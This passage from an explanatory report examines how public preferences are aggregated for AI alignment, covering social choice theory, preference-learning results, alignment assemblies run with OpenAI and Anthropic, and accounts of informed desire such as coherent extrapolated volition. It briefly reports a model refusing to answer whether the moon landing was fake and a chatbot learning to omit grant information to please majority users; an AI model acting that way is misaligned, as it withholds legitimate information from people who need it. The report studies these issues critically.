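The other argument is a theorem. Suppose that every person's preferences over gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that society's preferences do too. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Harsanyi proved that society's score must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

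score = Σ (weight of person) × (utility of person)

Roughly, this is because halving the chance of Maria's gain has to halve what it adds to society's score, whatever happens to Tom. A rule that multiplied their utilities, for instance, would violate this requirement when both outcomes were uncertain.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the sum ignores fairness. Suppose a government has one good to give to Ana or Ben, who would benefit equally. With equal weights, the sum is the same whether the government gives it to Ana for certain or tosses a coin, although the coin gives both of them a chance. Anyone who thinks the coin toss is better has to reject the condition that a society should treat gambles the way a consistent individual does. That condition seems reasonable to doubt, because an individual choosing only for herself doesn't have to be fair to other people.

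Even people who accept the theorem need to find the weights, since gambles don't show whether one unit of utility for Maria equals one unit for Tom. A common fix is to score each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. But with two societies, this makes the total a majority vote, which A wins 60 to 40. Someone who would hardly notice the difference gets the same influence as someone who would lose her home. Willingness to pay is no better, because a rich person may offer more for a small convenience than a poor person can offer for medicine.

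Comparisons between people needn't be exact, though. In the example, B has the higher average if each person in the minority gains more than 1.5 times as much as each person in the majority. If the 40 percent would keep their homes and the 60 percent would save five minutes commuting, a rough comparison is enough to favor B. The difficulty is serious when the gains are similar in size, or as different in kind as an interesting job and a sense of equality.

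### What a pooled score represents

A researcher can avoid these questions by pooling everyone's answers and fitting one score to each future, but the scores don't show why the answers differ. If 70 percent of the answers favour A over B, everyone might be unsure and lean slightly toward A, choosing it 70 percent of the time. Or 70 percent of people might firmly want A and 30 percent firmly want B. In the first case more information might settle the matter, while in the second the public needs a compromise or a way for both groups to live as they wish.

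The score is the same whether the population is unsure or divided. If she asked each person twice, and the answers were independent, 58 percent of the unsure population would give the same answer both times (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with everyone in the divided population.

Pooling people's comparisons also implicitly applies a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the standard method for learning from comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, which here means how often an option beats a randomly chosen alternative. At the model's best fit, each option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. Options with higher scores have higher predicted shares, so the scores rank options by their actual shares of wins.

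The method therefore has the same problem with society D as the Borda count. A model fitted to equal numbers of answers about A, B and D ranks B first and predicts that only 42 percent of people prefer A to B, although 60 percent do. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that people can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If everyone in that 60 percent claimed to prefer D to B, A would win again.

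Defenders of the Borda count can say that it favours options with broad support over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. In the example, nobody puts B last. This is a good reason to choose B only if D is a genuine alternative, rather than a copy of B that a researcher happened to include. Halpern and colleagues discuss a correction that gives less weight to options with many near-duplicates. The correction requires a measure of similarity, and deciding how similar two futures are is partly a moral judgment. For example, two societies that differ only in whether people may emigrate could count as near-duplicates or as entirely different.

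Some AI developers replace people's answers about each pair with the majority's choice before fitting a model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted model then ranks options by how many of these majority contests they win. Society A would win under this method despite D, but a 51 percent majority would count as much as a unanimous public.

### How much welfare the comparisons can miss

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from rich families and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so it learns to mention the grants less. This spares most users a small annoyance but deprives the others of information they need to afford university. The method does rank options by average utility if people's utilities vary around the average in the same random way for every option. Futures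 are unlikely to meet this condition, since some divide people far more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, however many there are. They also note that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, so a method that gives them less weight sometimes does good.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value to them. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any option could provide, divided by the average utility of what the method chooses, in the worst case. If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

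(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

where β measures how reliably people choose. If people pick the worst possible option over the best 1 percent of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34. In the worst case, society gets less than half of the average utility it could have had.

For example, suppose 2.3 percent of people would get a utility of 1 from society A and 0 from any other society, while everyone else would get 0 from A and 0.01 from any other society. The small group nearly always chooses A, and the large group chooses it slightly less than half the time. A then wins half of its comparisons, as does every other society, although its average utility is more than twice as high as theirs. If there are many societies, a researcher with only one answer from each person could find A only by luck.

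Maximal lotteries achieve the limit of 2.34. For the standard method, Gölz and colleagues prove only that the worst case is between 2.34 and 5.5. If the developers also require the trained system to stay close to an existing one, the loss can have no upper limit, depending on which pairs people compare. Typical losses could be much smaller than these worst cases. The worst cases are more severe when people make fewer mistakes, because mistakes are the only sign in the data that someone's preference is weak. If people picked the worst option over the best only once in a thousand times, the limit would rise to about 3.5.

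Average utility may not be the right goal either. Halpern and colleagues compare an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are the same, but someone who cares about inequality will prefer the first. One such objective is

average utility − α × (standard deviation of utilities)

where a larger α means more concern about inequality. It gives the first option a score of 2 and the second a score of 2 − α.

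Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person doesn't provide enough information for objectives like this. Suppose half the people in one country love the agency that licenses machines, half hate it, and nobody cares about anything else. In another country, people are divided in the same way about working hours. Every comparison splits evenly in both countries, so the pooled answers are identical, even though a powerful agency would bitterly divide the first country and leave the second indifferent.

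Two comparisons per person are enough to tell the countries apart, because a person who favours the agency in one question will favour it in another. One question that also asks whether the preference is strong works too. Ge and colleagues prove that either kind of answer can reveal the full range of preferences in a population, given enough people. Survey researchers should therefore ask each person several questions and keep a record of which answers belong together, which costs little. (This wouldn't help with the egalitarian in Flanigan and Si's example, because her concern for equality doesn't show up in any of her separate answers.)

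Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, which seems to contradict the earlier results. Their proof assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that researchers can ask about any combination of features, and that everyone's weights have the same overall size. The last assumption is a simple way to put people on a common scale, but it means that nobody cares more than anyone else overall, which rules out the case of a minority with 10 units at stake and a majority with 1.

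### Children, animals and people who don't exist yet

The discussion so far covers only people who can answer a survey. A survey of adults about 2060 includes seventy-year-olds, few of whom will be alive then, and leaves out ten-year-olds, who will be about 44. Teenagers could take part themselves. For younger children, the demographer Paul Demeny suggested in 1986 that parents could vote on their behalf. But a parent who wants society A for its short working week may not separate her own preference from what her daughter will want as an adult.

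Animals can express some preferences. Since the 1970s, researchers have let hens choose between different kinds of cages and measured how hard they will push to reach a nest. These experiments provide some evidence about how a future society should keep hens, but a hen can't compare society A with society B. If researchers add up only people's scores, animal suffering counts only as much as respondents care about it. Doubling the number of animals on factory farms would not change the total unless it bothered a respondent.

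A survey could include stand-ins for future people. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, some residents took part in planning workshops as if they were living in 2060, while others spoke as themselves. This can draw attention to interests that people would otherwise overlook, but the stand-ins are still guessing, and someone has to decide how many votes they get. If 601 stand-ins joined the original 3,000 respondents and all voted for B, they would overturn society A's majority. Adding stand-ins could also count future people's interests twice, because many respondents will already have thought of their grandchildren.

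It is even unclear whom the stand-ins for people not yet born represent. The society we choose will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few decades societies A and B would contain largely different people. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A woman born in society A in 2045 would probably never have existed in society B. If she is glad to be alive, she can't say that B would have been better for her, even if its inhabitants would have been happier. The future people of each society might vote for the one in which they exist.

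The number of people can also differ between futures. Suppose society A would have 10 million new people with a utility of 8 each, and society B would have 15 million with a utility of 6. A has the higher average, but B has the higher total, 90 million against 80 million. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle which is better, because it applies only when the same people exist whatever happens. Parfit showed that maximizing the total can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. But maximizing the average can count the birth of someone with a good life as a loss if other people have better lives.

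The arbitrary zero point of people's scores also matters when populations differ. If the population is constant, adding or subtracting the same number for everyone changes every total equally. But if we subtract 5 from each score in the example, A's total becomes 30 million and B's becomes 15 million, so A ranks higher. To use a total, a researcher has to know which score represents a life that is just worth living, and she can't learn this by asking people which society they prefer, no matter how many comparisons they make.

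## Alignment assemblies and what they ask an AI to do

Every rule for combining preferences is open to some objection, but a company that runs a chatbot still has to decide how the chatbot should answer people. Alignment assemblies start from these decisions. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project described its first assemblies as a way of "connecting the public to power", because a few companies, their suppliers and investors, and policymakers make most of the decisions about AI.

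An assembly needs someone who can act on the results and agrees in advance to consider them. The organisers call this party a "committed audience", and having one distinguishes an assembly from an ordinary poll about AI. The commitment can be quite small. In one assembly, OpenAI agreed to join a discussion with participants, consider the findings and respond to them, but did not commit to adopting any. In another, Anthropic agreed to train an experimental chatbot on the results.

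People in an assembly usually judge something much narrower than a described future. They vote on statements about AI, propose principles for it or rank its answers. The Collective Intelligence Project lists a core question for each of its 2023 assemblies. One was how Taiwan's government should respond to generative AI. Another was how Creative Commons, which provides free copyright licences, should respond when developers train AI on work under those licences.

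### Ranking risks for OpenAI

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the assembly with OpenAI. For two weeks in June 2023, a sample of 1,000 Americans that matched the census in age, gender, income and region said what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". They used the same wiki-survey website as the New York mayor's office. After moderation, the pool held 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants. A statement's score is roughly the percentage of its comparisons that it won.

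| What participants wanted to make sure of (paraphrased) | Score |
|---|---:|
| People fully understand AI and don't over-rely on something they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful answers | 64 |
| People use AI to help and not to hurt | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and developers are open about what each part does | 63 |

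Participants wrote all five. If authorship made no difference, this would happen only about 0.3 percent of the time, so the organisers seem to have missed things that people cared about. But statements added late probably received fewer votes, so chance would put some of them at the top and others at the bottom. The lowest-ranked statement, which called for dropping regulations and letting AI "run wild", also reads as though a participant wrote it.

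The winning statement contains two ideas, so someone could vote for it because she wants schools to teach how chatbots work or because she wants people to use chatbots less. The Collective Intelligence Project treated it mainly as a worry about overreliance and recommended that developers measure how far users depend on their models. Six participants discussed the results with OpenAI, and some did say they were losing the habit of thinking for themselves, but their comments don't show what the other 994 meant by their votes.

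The organisers also sorted the statements into fifteen categories. Oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores, above every category of specific risk, and fear of overbearing regulation had the lowest. OpenAI replied that it agreed overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, and pointed to work it was already doing. Democracy Technologies' *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley* notes that the reply doesn't describe any specific steps OpenAI took as a result.

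### Who writes the menu

Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and insults from the pool. They also removed statements that nobody could act on, such as one participant's statement that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all.

Removing an option can change what the remaining votes seem to mean. Suppose 30 percent of participants want no AI, 40 percent want AI under strict rules, and 30 percent want it under loose rules. If the survey offers only strict and loose rules, the first group will presumably choose strict ones. It will then look as if 70 percent want strictly regulated AI, when more than four in ten of those people want no AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's first finding was that "people want regulation", but its data can't show how many of them would have preferred to stop.

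The organisers also wrote their 92 statements to correspond to possible evaluations, the tests developers use to see what a model can do and how it behaves. They give three reasons for focusing on evaluations. Evaluations are specific enough for a company to act on, yet flexible enough to suit many different results. They are also cumulative, since a company can test for both manipulation and bias if people worry about both. Finally, policymakers need to know how language models behave to make good decisions about them.

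Because of the second reason, much of the trouble with voting doesn't arise. If OpenAI can test for the top twenty risks, it doesn't need a complete ranking, so a majority cycle among those twenty would do little harm. A country choosing between society A and society B can't pursue both in the same way.

The organisers also didn't think they could simply hand the task to the public. Andresen (2023), in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, quotes Divya Siddarth, one of the Project's founders, saying that you can't ask people which evaluations they would design. Her co-founder Saffron Huang added that the public's worries should count, but that experts know what is plausible to test. This approach is sensible if the purpose is to improve OpenAI's tests, and a survey was very unlikely to make OpenAI close. The menu becomes a problem when someone reads the result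 as what Americans want from AI in general.

Participants still went partly beyond the options they were given. Their main concerns were not limited to evaluations, and only one of the report's six recommendations was to create new ones. The moderators could also have kept the statement about dabbling in the pool and told OpenAI which results it could not carry out. That would have taken very little effort, and readers would know how participants judged the statement.

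### A constitution from the public

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, to follow a constitution, a set of written principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. But they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

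Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, using a version of Polis, a website for large-scale discussion. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, and submitted 1,127 in all. Moderation reduced the pool to 275. As in the OpenAI exercise, it removed some proposals because the method could not implement them. For example, a participant wanted AI to report illegal activity, but changing a chatbot's constitution would not enable it to do that.

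Polis then divided participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

GAC = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Suppose group 1 is twice as large as group 2. If 86 percent of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. If 97 percent of group 1 and 64 percent of group 2 agree with another statement, its overall support is also 86 percent, but it scores only 0.97 × 0.64 = 0.62. The formula is meant to prevent a large group from imposing principles that a smaller one dislikes.

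The public constitution included only statements that scored at least 0.723. The researchers arrived at this cut-off by working down the list until the public constitution had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They matched the numbers to make the two constitutions easier to compare and to reduce the risk that training would fail, not because they thought 0.723 was enough agreement.

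The public constitution left out the most divisive statements. Democracy Technologies reports that 56 percent of participants wanted AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, with 25 percent against, and 58 percent wanted it to address historical injustices, with 27 percent against. Leaving these statements out doesn't make the chatbot neutral, because the rest of its training will still determine how it treats marginalised people who use it. The same filter, applied to futures, would probably discard the claim that everyone should receive an equal share of what machines produce. The public constitution for 2060 would then omit the main difference between societies A and B.

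Next, the researchers had to turn opinions into training instructions. In Anthropic's method, a model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns from these picks. Huang and colleagues therefore rewrote "AI should be respectful" as "Choose the response that is most respectful." They tried to change the wording as little as possible, but the meaning still shifts. Someone who thinks a chatbot should be respectful may only want it not to be rude, and might find the most respectful answer tiresome.

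About half the ideas in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public one puts more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, and tends to promote good behaviour where Anthropic's discourages bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language and knowledge test, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
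| School mathematics test, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rating by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rating by people | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 22 points means winning about 53 percent of comparisons. That difference was barely statistically significant. The model with the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine areas the researchers tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

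The differences fit the constitutions fairly well, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. Participants also judged each statement separately, so they never said what the model should do when helpfulness conflicts with impartiality. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* argues that developers who pursue a single aligned model rely on an "illusion of consensus", since people openly disagree about matters such as guardrails and how human a chatbot should seem. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation, but people who agree with two principles can still disagree about which should take priority when they conflict.

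Anthropic did not release the experimental model, but the exercise may have had some influence on Claude 3, which it released later. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Claude 3's constitution gained a principle encouraging respect for disability rights. The public constitution had a principle favoring adaptability to people with disabilities, which was not a focus of Anthropic's earlier one.

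### Drafting a policy in rounds

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) had the public and experts take turns improving a text. The process produced guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts.

Each set of guidelines began with a collective dialogue, in which 200 to 300 Americans read about the issue, answered open-ended questions and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on every answer, so software estimated the missing votes, as in the New York wiki survey. The researchers then looked for answers with support in every demographic group, scoring each answer by its support in the group that liked it least. GPT-4, a language model, turned the highest-scoring answers into policy clauses, and the researchers chose which to keep. Experts revised this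 draft, participants in a second public dialogue suggested further changes, and about 1,000 people voted on the final version.

Each run took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people. Between 75 and 81 percent supported the final guidelines, and support was at least 70 percent in every age group, religion, race and political party that the researchers examined.

This is an impressive result for so little money, and the public got to see the finished text. But the final voters judged only one set of guidelines. They might have given the same support to a stricter set, or to the rules that AI companies already used. The 75 percent support therefore shows that voters found the guidelines acceptable, not that they preferred them to alternatives. The experts also came from the organisers' personal networks. A second team with different contacts could run the process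 on the same issue, and voters could then compare the two results.

### Ranking answers instead of principles

People may emphasise different values when they judge a chatbot's actual answers than when they describe what they want in general. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares the general wishes in the PRISM survey with the reasons people in another dataset gave for preferring one answer to another. Words related to tone appeared in 25.5 percent of the wishes but 3.6 percent of the reasons. For fairness, the shares were 11.5 and 0.7 percent. Directness was more common in the reasons (14.2 percent) than in the wishes (8.3 percent). Part of the contrast may arise because the two datasets come from different people and cover different subjects, since fairness rarely comes up in some requests, such as for help with a spreadsheet.

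In the study described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries read invented requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their rankings. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Participants didn't have to read the Spec, because GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's models, ranked the same answers according to it.

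People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80 percent isn't a pure measure of support for the Spec because, as OpenAI points out, the document leaves room for interpretation and the model had already been trained on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

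OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording for the Spec and tested whether rankings based on that wording came closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed something the automated method had missed, that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the responses of a million people.

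Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, practical constraints and changes already in progress. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's post, describes one change that passed. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a particular politician or party, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their characteristics.

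OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that many participants supported. It refused to allow political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It said that allowing erotica for consenting adults fitted its own intentions, but put this off until it had done more work on safeguards.

The first refusal may well have been right. A participant who sees one message for one user has no reason to object, even if she would hate an election in which every voter receives a different message. Her judgment of a single answer doesn't account for the combined effect of millions of them, just as the egalitarian's separate answers about Ana and Ben didn't account for equality. OpenAI could have described such an election to participants and asked again, but its staff decided what the wider consequences were and how much they mattered. OpenAI also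 never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) makes a similar complaint about earlier projects, in which people supply data but have no power over the finished model.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from OpenAI, looks more closely at people's reasons. It used criteria that participants in the same study had rated from −10 to +10, according to how much they wanted an answer to avoid or meet each one. Participants saw six ready-made criteria per request and could write their own. The researchers then scored new answers by these criteria and asked 982 people to rank them. People preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60 percent of pairs, when guessing would give 50. The criteria therefore partly explain people's choices but leave much of the variation between individuals unexplained.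 The ready-made criteria may also have influenced what people thought of, and participants did not rate criteria that others had written.

### Assemblies in 2026

The Collective Intelligence Project has moved from one-off pilots toward permanent institutions. Its *Democracy and AI* sets out plans to make the Global Dialogues a standing programme in 2026 and to question some of the same people repeatedly. It also describes Weval, a system that turns public priorities into tests that companies and governments can run on AI models. For example, if people say that a chatbot should admit when it is unsure, a test can show which chatbots do. Publishing the results could put pressure on companies that never agreed to consider the public's priorities.

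The questions have also become broader. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) already described the dialogues as about "positive-sum futures". In August 2026, after the dialogue on guaranteed jobs and income, the project published the views of 1,103 people in 69 countries on AI and democracy. These subjects are closer to societies A and B than chatbot behavior is, but no single company can implement the answers.

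Governments can sometimes fill that role. In May 2026, California opened an online programme called Engaged California to all residents and asked for their views on AI. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), from the governor's office, support was strongest for holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. Unlike OpenAI's evaluation team, a state can pass laws about data centres. But residents who choose to take part may differ from those who don't, and the governor's office says the recommendations will "help guide" policy, which is no firmer a promise than OpenAI's was.

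Other reformers want to connect many local assemblies to international decisions. Researchers and campaigners published a white paper on a "citizens' track" for AI governance in July 2026, to coincide with the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks leaders to create "docking points", places in the system where officials must consider evidence from public deliberation. Funders would pay for community assemblies and the institutions that link them to global meetings. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (2026) stresses that communication should run both ways, so communities would also hear back.

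A docking point is in effect a committed audience that many assemblies can share. Each village would no longer need to find its own minister, but someone would have to combine the results of assemblies that had discussed different questions. The plan was still at an early stage in September 2026, when Citizens' Track on AI was holding workshops to design a toolkit for the local assemblies.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. It could discuss whether humankind should be dabbling in AI, because no sponsor would have ruled the question out. But nobody would have promised to listen to it either, so independence and influence may be hard to combine.

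### From a chatbot's rules to a society

One request in Hitzig and colleagues' study was for a chatbot to say whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Participants generally wanted it to cite evidence from real trials and present both sides, and they disliked the idea of it taking one side. These preferences don't show whether participants want a basic income. Maria, who would choose guaranteed jobs, could rate every criterion the same as Tom, who would choose the income.

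The model with the public constitution also shows this gap. Its answers to political questions matched Americans' opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model's did, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. Many Americans apparently don't want a chatbot to have political opinions, even though they have their own.

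Rules for chatbots, such as being respectful, accurate and accessible, are compatible with a huge range of societies, including both society A and society B. To infer a preference between the two from such rules, a researcher would need to know why people support them. Someone who fears overreliance may want clearer warnings on today's chatbots or a society where people keep doing most of the work themselves. One of the six participants who met OpenAI came close to judging a future when imagining AI making every decision better than people do: "Maybe it is better, but it also scares me a lot." That remark came up in conversation and is not reflected in any of the top five statements.

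The organisers could reply that they never set out to rank societies, and that narrow questions are a better use of people's time. Siddarth told Democracy Technologies that anyone who wants to affect the technology has to start where the decisions are being made. She added that her organisation could have spent ten years designing a perfect process, but ran pilots to show what was possible. Narrow questions do have advantages. People can read a chatbot's answer and judge it directly, while they can only imagine society A. A company can act on the answers within months and reverse a bad rule, and outsiders can check whether it acted. After a survey about 2060, it may be unclear who should act.

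This is a good case for asking narrow questions first, but many narrow decisions can add up to a society that nobody chose. A company might hold fair public consultations on its chatbot's tone, political neutrality and warnings, but never ask the public about the chatbot replacing half the jobs in a town.

An assembly could consider one decision on which societies A and B differ, such as whether a national agency should license new machines, and a ministry could agree beforehand to publish a reply. Participants would need to know who would run the agency and what would happen to the businesses it turned down. They should also be able to say that their answer depends on something else, such as who owns the machines, because a person may want the agency only if a tenth of the population owns nearly everything.

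## Whether a preferred future is one that ought to be pursued

A ministry that has promised to answer the public may find that the public wants something wrong. Suppose that 10 percent of a country's people speak a minority language. In society G, as today, the state runs schools in both languages and hires speakers of either. In society F, it closes the minority's schools and hires only people who grew up speaking the majority language. A careful survey finds that 80 percent of the population prefer F. The other 20 percent, including everyone in the minority, prefer G. Respondents heard good arguments on both sides, F won under every wording, and the minority took part in proportion to its numbers.

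The survey shows that most people prefer society F. It does not show that F is good or that the ministry is entitled to bring it about. Those two questions are also separate. A parliament can be entitled to pass a foolish tax law, and a stranger who breaks into Maria's house and arranges her kitchen well does some good but has no right to do it. Gabriel gives a more serious example, in which using an innocent person as a scapegoat could be wrong even if it prevents violence and so serves the society's interest.

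### What people would want if they knew more

Some philosophers hold that a thing is good for a person if she would want it when fully informed. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts. He expected many desires to fail this test, such as those that rest on a false belief or an atypical experience. A man who wants society F because a speaker of the minority language once cheated him might stop wanting it.

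On Peter Railton's account in *Moral Realism* (1986), what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk is hard to digest, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids instead. Railton treats the informed self as an adviser because what it wants for itself may be a poor guide to what is good for the actual person. For instance, a fully informed person has no use for a map but would want their lost counterpart to have one.

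These accounts define what is good for each person separately, so they could imply that F is good for many in the majority and bad for everyone in the minority. For moral questions, Railton proposed a social point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. From that point of view, the 80 percent is not decisive, because it doesn't show how much anyone gains or loses.

More information might not change the majority's minds either. Gabriel, following David Hume, points out that a person can be fully informed, reason well and still want to harm others. Someone could picture as vividly as Brandt asks a child failing in a classroom where she barely understands the teacher, and still prefer society F.

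### Extrapolating everyone at once

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) turns this idea into a goal for a superintelligent AI, which would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to "the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. This is a short extrapolation because Fred would agree at once if someone told him where the diamond was. In a long one, Fred would not understand his own volition. By this measure, a deliberative poll extrapolates only a short distance.

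Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong and consistent extrapolated wish of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one of 60 percent, and blocking a change would take less agreement than making one. The minority might therefore be able to stop society F, unless F's supporters still wanted it strongly after extrapolation.

But Yudkowsky began to doubt these rules before he finished the essay, because they could make it too hard for humanity to replace whatever the programmers started with. He also decided against starting from each individual's separate volition, because the programmers would then have to permanently decide who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. So the design does not guarantee the minority its schools.

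One possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. Such a judge might reject society F. But Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the year 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, so a judge from their time might have blocked moral progress.

It is also unclear whether extrapolation discovers people's existing wishes or creates new ones. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game will eventually die out. If we taught the hunter-gatherer enough mathematics, he might come to care about the answer, but it would be odd to say that he had wanted it all along.

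### Can one person judge every life?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that anyone could be informed in the way these theories require. To compare two lives, the informed Maria has to know what each is like from the inside. No description is enough for some lives, such as that of Paul's vampires, so she would have to live them. But living one life changes what the next is like. In one of Sobel's examples, an Amish person doesn't know what other ways of life society offers, and Maria can't learn what that is like after twenty years in New York. She might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but the memory of not knowing any alternative may mean little to her once she remembers dozens.

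Connie Rosati added in 1995 that whoever compares the lives must have a particular character. A timid Maria and a bold Maria could react differently to the same memories, and neither reaction is neutral. If the process changes Maria's character completely, it is hard to see why the resulting person's advice should have any authority over her.

A defender can reply by replacing the single standpoint with those of many informed Marias, who lived the lives in different orders and have different temperaments. If they all prefer one life to another, that life ranks higher, and if they disagree, the two lives stay unranked. They might never agree on whether a nun's life is better than a surgeon's, but they would probably agree that a teacher in the minority is worse off once the state has closed her school and barred her from other public jobs. Sobel himself did not abandon the general approach,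 and in *From Valuing to Value* (2016) he defends the view that what is good for a person depends on what she cares about.

### Values instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that even informed preferences are the wrong target. People construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what matters to them rather than the goal itself.

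Surveys can also fail to separate what people want for themselves from what they think is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Adding up these answers makes sense for pleasing users, but not for deciding what the chatbot should do, where copyright holders might deserve a veto. Some of the 80 percent may likewise have meant only that society F would suit them.

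Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that people with different values could agree on, rather than maximize preferences. Developers should be able to justify these standards to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. The teacher has good reason to reject society F, however many people want it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people who can't agree can often use separate AI systems without doing one another much harm. Such separation is harder with a whole society, although society G's two school systems come close.

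*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a way to collect values directly. It defines values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely a means to something else. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, whether they can talk intimately there reflects a value, while whether it is open is just a practical requirement. A chatbot asks people what they pay attention to in meaningful choices and summarises each value on a card. Participants then see two cards and say which value is wiser in a particular situation. One value is wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, perhaps because it clarifies what was important about the other. These judgments form a "moral graph", a network with arrows from less wise values to wiser ones.

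Klingefjord and colleagues don't want to average values or pick the most popular, because this would ignore people's different circumstances and discard what some have learned. They tested the method with 500 Americans on three divisive requests to a chatbot, including one for advice about abortion. Values from women who had sought such advice often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these women experts. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought the graph was fair even if others didn't judge their value the wisest.

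Interviews like these might reveal that many supporters of society F want to understand their neighbours, which free language classes could achieve without closing any schools. But if the majority sincerely considers national unity wiser than loyalty to a minority language, the graph will favour F. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their approach isn't well suited to situations that are basically about who gains or loses power.

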